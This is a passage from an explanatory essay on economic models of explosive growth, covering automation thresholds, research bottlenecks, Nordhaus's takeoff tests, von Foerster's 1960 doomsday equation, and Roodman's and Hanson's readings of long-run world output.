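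An elasticity of exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which economists multiply the inputs together after raising each to a power. Aghion and colleagues interpret the power on capital as the share of tasks that machines perform. Let a be that share in making goods and r the share in research, and let research productivity vary with existing knowledge to the power h. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − a)%, because richer societies invest more. A 1% rise in capital eventually improves technology by r/(1 − h)%. If the original 1% comes back as more than 1%, growth explodes. When output is proportional to technology, the condition is

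r / [(1 − a)(1 − h)] > 1

With h at 1/2, automating just over a third of the tasks in both activities is enough for a Type II explosion.

The proof printed in 2019 has a mistake in its last step, but the result is correct. Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, as Charles Jones acknowledges in the margin of the copy on his Stanford page. Jones also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he calls elegant.

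Whether growth explodes depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is above 1, capital can replace researchers entirely, and growth explodes even without new automation. If it is below 1, the tasks that people still perform limit growth, and only complete automation produces an explosion. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case.

### Nordhaus's takeoff

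In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) examined the case where the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs is above 1. His model combines labour with "information capital", which improves at a constant rate. He points out that production also needs labour, energy and materials. If information is a poor substitute for these, its share of income shrinks towards zero and output per head eventually stops growing, however fast computers improve. If it is a good substitute, firms use more and more of it, until the economy consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital.

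In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more effective each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth takes off after about 70 years. By year 80, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, but output is growing so fast that wages still rise by 200% a year.

Nordhaus calls this a Singularity with unbounded growth. The growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. Once capital's share is close to 100%, output grows at h + s·Y/K, where h now stands for the 10% improvement in capital and Y/K rises as e^(ht). The second term doubles about every seven years, so output follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve. Output would follow a hyperbola only if h rose as the economy grew, but Nordhaus holds h constant.

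The elasticity must also be above 1 in production. If consumers readily switch to information goods but firms cannot replace other inputs with information, growth only rises to the information sector's rate and stays there.

### Ideas, slow tasks and physical limits

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to the growth explosions in their own models, beginning with the evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. One explanation is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. AI could overcome this, because it can absorb far more than a person. Another is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. In that case AI may improve the search for ideas, but in the paper's fishing analogy, "it would not change what is in the pond".

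This objection can change whether a model produces a singularity. Jones and Tonetti (2026) set h at −2 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, so each doubling of knowledge cuts the flow of new ideas from a given effort by three quarters. Under the Cobb-Douglas condition, a singularity would then require machines to perform more than three quarters of the tasks in goods and research, instead of a third.

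Essential tasks that improve slowly are a separate obstacle to explosive growth, even if AI is brilliant at research. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits how much work they can extract from heat. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the power stations eventually matter more for growth. Aghion and colleagues construct an economy in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady 2% and workers continue to earn about two-thirds of income. The example requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress, which they admit is extreme.

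Nordhaus is less worried about physical limits. He calculates that the energy needed per computation has fallen by a factor of about 10¹³ since ENIAC, an early computer. But most physical work lacks the room for miniaturisation that computation had, and lifting a tonne of steel, for example, still takes nearly as much energy as it did in the 1940s.

Rapid innovation can also slow growth by making research unprofitable. If human researchers must complete part of every invention, and each invention makes the last one obsolete almost immediately, their work earns nothing and research stops.

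### A network of research sectors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the feedback in AI research itself. In a plainer account, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues begin with Anthropic's and OpenAI's stated plans to use their models to develop the next ones, and trace the idea to Good.

One growth model has a network of research sectors, each facing diminishing returns. Two feedback loops counteract them. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

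A network of sectors can grow explosively even if no sector would do so alone. As a made-up example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software and 0.3% in hardware, and that a 1% improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.8% in hardware and 0.3% in software. In a model of either sector alone, progress dies away, because each improvement leads to a smaller one. But if both sectors improve by 1%, each then improves by a further 1.1%, and growth explodes.

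Davidson and colleagues simulate the full automation of software research and of 5% of research tasks elsewhere, using a model calibrated to trends in AI progress. The simulation reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. In the one-equation formula, six years would require φ·g to be about 1/6, for example a φ of 0.5 and a starting growth rate of 33% a year. AI has improved at least that fast, while rich economies grow at around 2% a year. The six-year figure therefore depends on AI's pace of progress carrying over to the rest of the economy.

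Davidson and colleagues note that AI labs increasingly use AI to speed up AI research. Their simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it does not predict when an explosion would occur. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, a condition their critics dispute.

### How tight the bottlenecks are

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones calculated how much AI could speed up research in a field with a fixed budget. He assumed that machines account for a third of research spending, roughly the non-labour share in official figures. The table applies his formula to the extreme case in which machines become infinitely good at every task they perform.

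| Human research tasks that machines take over | Greatest speed-up, elasticity 1/2 | Greatest speed-up, elasticity 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 225 times | about 3,400 times |

At an elasticity of 1/2, a tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however intelligent the machines are. If AI improves only half of the tasks that machines already do, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges stays the same, the 2.25 in the first row drops to 1.44. In Jones's model, bottlenecks keep the effect of intelligence small while people do much of the work, but the maximum effect rises very steeply as their share shrinks, as the last row shows.

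Jones takes the value of 1/2 from an earlier study of research teams in hundreds of fields. That study measured how well people substitute for one another, which may differ from how well machines substitute for people. He adds that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field's understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

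Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same example and notes that people must still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his point that a present-day desktop is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. This is good evidence that arithmetic alone was never the main constraint, but weaker evidence about a technology that could also take over most of the other tasks.

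Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure the constraint for the whole economy, using an elasticity of 0.3. By their formula, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1%, since software makes up only 2% of the economy. Automating all cognitive labour, a third of the economy by their estimate, would raise output by 19% (they report 18%). These figures assume that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally productive there, the gain would be closer to 50%. With an elasticity of 3/4, automating cognitive labour would more than triple output even if the displaced workers stayed idle.

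Their full model lets automation speed up the research that leads to more automation. In the March 2026 version, which they mark as preliminary, Jones and Tonetti run it with two sets of numbers:

- With machines improving as they have across US private business, growth creeps up from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend.
- With machines everywhere improving as fast as in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

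The second case has a returns parameter φ of 1.06 and starts in 2020 with growth of g = 4.2%, so the formula 1/(φ·g) gives a singularity after 23 years. In the simulation it takes about 40 years, because the tasks that still need humans slow growth. The assumed starting growth rate was also about twice the actual rate, so the real economy is already behind this path.

The first case is less secure than its smooth curve suggests. Jones and Tonetti estimate their measure of returns at 0.95, and an explosion requires a value above 1. They asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call "heroic". If the resulting rate of automation is halved, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. With errors that large, the data cannot show whether the economy is above or below the threshold.

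So bottlenecks delay the explosion in this model but prevent it only if some tasks will always need people. The disagreement with Davidson and colleagues is largely about how fast machines take over tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) likewise argues that another version of Jones and Tonetti's paper has automation coming too late. The fastest scenario in that version reaches 13% growth by 2040, while the blogger expects earlier automation to bring at least 30% by then.

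## Singularity curves tested on population and economic history

Growth models predict an explosion under certain conditions. Several researchers have used historical data, beginning with the size of the human population, to check whether the real world meets those conditions.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. In most species, they reasoned, a larger population means more competition, which slows growth. But people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They wrote this as

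dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k)

where N is the number of people and a and k are constants. This is the general growth equation with a returns parameter φ of 1/k, and its solution is N = K/(T − t)^k, which becomes infinite at date T.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve N = K/(T − t)^k to them by least squares, where N is population and t is the year. They found k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and T = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Since k is almost exactly 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before T.

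The fitted doomsday date, T, falls in mid-November 2026, and the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The curve held up well for more than thirty years. A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, listed on Stuart Umpleby's website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms wrote in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. Population then quickly fell behind the curve. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were just over 6 billion, and more than 200 billion for the start of 2026, when there were about 8.3 billion.

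The growth rate diverged from the equation much earlier than the population level did. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, as David Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Under the equation, it would have kept rising, to 14% a year by 2020. Population stayed close to the curve for a quarter of a century after growth had begun to slow, because a change in the growth rate takes a long time to have a visible effect on the level.

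Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. The 1960 equation does not include this effect of technology on family size.

As the doomsday date approached, *Science* published a reflection by Birchenall on von Foerster's 1960 paper. Rocha (2026) writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the reflection covers the equation's successes and final failure but misses the joke. In Rocha's view, von Foerster never expected doomsday and wanted to show that some control would have to keep the population in bounds. The 1960 paper partly supports him. It proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to just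 over two children, and fertility has since fallen most of the way to that level. But although the infinite population was a joke, the paper made a serious claim about the trend. It stated with "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and that its authors could date doomsday to within about ten years.

Fitting a new curve can always postpone the predicted date. The interactive model in *End of the world in 2026?* gives a fairly good fit with doomsday around 2100 and k = 1.17. But on that curve, population should now be growing by 1.6% a year, whereas it is actually growing by less than 1%.

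### Roodman's random hyperbola

Since the 1960s, rising output has gone less into larger families and more into higher incomes, so output is now a better measure of the feedback than population. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (four million people living on $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion.

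Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added chance to the hyperbola:

growth rate = s·Y^φ + δ + a random shock

Here Y is world output, s is a constant and δ is a small steady rate of decay. The shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and each one affects all later growth. Roodman estimated φ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories, and actual history stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles.

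David Roodman had hoped that adding chance to his growth model would make an explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time, merely possible. Instead, starting from output in 2019, the probability in the model of never exploding is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

That range assumes the equation is right. Changing the data moves the median to 2041 or 2060, and fitting the same equation to population alone moves it to 2175. The model fails when fitted to income per person, because the typical history it generates explodes before 6600 BCE.

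Recent growth doesn't fit the curve well either. The formula 1/(φ·g) gives the number of years until the explosion, where g is the annual growth rate. With φ at 0.55, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires a growth rate of about 6.5% in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year, and at that rate the explosion would come in about 2068. When Roodman stopped his data in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, and adding the data through 2019 moved it to 2047.

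Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and comparing its predictions with the next figure. Output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. Independent shocks should not produce such runs, so the model is missing something that lasts for decades.

The mechanism behind the hyperbola is more conventional than its forecast. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. Investing this output adds 4 units to each input, which triples them, so output rises ninefold to 36. In the next generation it reaches 1,764. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that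 technology and population grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

In Roodman's fuller model, population rises with output, and growth can explode even if new ideas become much harder to find. Without that link, growth no longer explodes under his illustrative numbers and his estimate from US data of how quickly research is getting harder. The fall in birth rates that ended von Foerster's curve may therefore have ended Roodman's too. Machines that could replace workers would restore the link, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion.

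He takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could collapse as well as take off, though he does not expect infinite output. When his model included natural resources that production uses up, output rose steeply and then fell to zero.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) had already read much the same history differently in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. Instead of one accelerating curve, he fitted a few periods of steady exponential growth, or "modes", to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. His preferred version has three:

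| Mode | Doubling time of output | Becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's model, industry takes over from farming gradually, which is why it becomes dominant so late. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 150 times as fast as farming. Hanson took a third ratio from evolution by comparing hunting output with the largest animal brains, which had grown about 150 times more slowly. If the next jump in growth rate is similar, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

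This narrow range depends on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which gives a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years. That version did better in his test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold growth.

The three-mode version has since erred in the other direction, overestimating growth. Its growth rate for 2020, when farming and industry should have contributed equally, is the average of their two rates, or about 5.5% a year. That is well above the actual rate, though closer to it than Roodman's 6.5%.

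Hanson's dates for the next growth mode are much vaguer than his growth rates. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. His other ways of comparing the modes give dates from 2067 to 2120. A critic quoted on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most people who heard it would die before anyone could check it.

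No single mode has a finite-time singularity, but an endless series of them could. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and grows over a hundred times faster than the last, the modes get shorter, like the design times in the halving example, and their total length is finite. Hanson thinks physical limits would end the series within a few decades of the next transition.

### Why ancient data cannot decide

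Hanson reports an average error of under 2% for his exponentials and 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But each of his versions has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has only three. With enough terms, exponentials can imitate a hyperbola as closely as one likes, because a hyperbola is itself a sum of exponentials with every possible growth rate r:

1/(T − t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−r(T − t)) dr

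Telling the two readings apart requires knowing whether growth rose steadily during the farming era or stayed roughly constant until industry began. Errors in estimated levels badly distort the growth rates needed to settle this. Roodman uses published margins of error for population of 5% in 1900, 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE. At Hanson's farming rate, output slightly more than doubles in a thousand years. If the estimate for the year 1 is 50% too high, the measured growth rate over the next thousand years is about half the true one.

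The two datasets also contain fewer independent observations than data points. Hanson and Roodman rely on the same population estimates for most of the period since 10,000 BCE, and much of each output series is itself derived from population. Direct evidence of income is so scarce that Roodman filled many gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. Hanson used figures that the economist Brad DeLong had derived from population growth.

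Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed only the broad pattern that the modern phase of growth has been far shorter and faster than the earlier ones. Either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain this pattern.

The most recent data are the best, and they are stronger evidence against the hyperbola than against Hanson's growth modes. If growth were hyperbolic, its rate would have risen noticeably over the past sixty years, and it has not. Hanson's modes allow long periods of steady growth, so those years count against only his faster estimate for industry. They don't show whether another mode will follow.

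### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus used US statistics rather than ancient data. In the growth model where information can readily replace labour, several measurable quantities change as a takeoff approaches, and he looked for those changes. The table gives his results from the January 2017 version of the paper.

| Quantity | Expected before a takeoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
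| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative: highest in the 1950s, 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Weakly positive: up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Negative: falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Weakly positive: rising slowly |
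| Unmeasured productivity growth | Large | Negative |

The last test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss improvements in digital technology. If they did, industries that buy this technology would seem to produce more and more from the same measured inputs. Nordhaus found no such broad increase outside information technology.

He then estimated when growth would reach 20% a year, his definition of a takeoff. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital's share of income passes 80%. He calculated that if the share kept rising at its recent rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2100, plus or minus twenty years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach the same share. He summarised both results as 100 years or more.

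Newer income figures hardly change the first date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of nonfarm business output at just under 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves about 46% for capital. At Nordhaus's pace, capital's share would reach 80% in the late 2090s.

Nordhaus's straight-line projection of capital's share is a weak point. In his model, the share rises faster as growth picks up, so if the model is right, a straight line gives too late a date. If the model is wrong, the share may be rising for unrelated reasons. Nordhaus admits that economists don't understand the increase well, and some attribute much of it to housing or measurement error. The information-capital test most needs repeating, because its projection uses data from 1960 to 2012, before companies began building AI data centres on a large scale.

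All six tests face a more basic objection. If growth takes off only after machines can do some critical task, such as research, earlier statistics may show nothing unusual. In Hanson's example of a transition, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040, which no statistician would notice, and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040.

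Nordhaus's tests can still detect a gradual takeoff. In his model, capital's share of income rises for decades before growth reaches 20%, so if machines approach a threshold task by task, signs of their progress should appear in the data. The tests are much weaker evidence against a sudden takeoff.

Hanson suggests looking within the economy for an activity that already grows at the rate of the next growth mode. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Anyone who had tracked journals rather than total output might have anticipated the industrial growth rate. But most fast-growing activities slow down once they depend on the rest of the economy. A fast-growing sector is a sign of a takeoff only when its share of the economy also starts to rise quickly, which is what Nordhaus's information-capital test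 measures.
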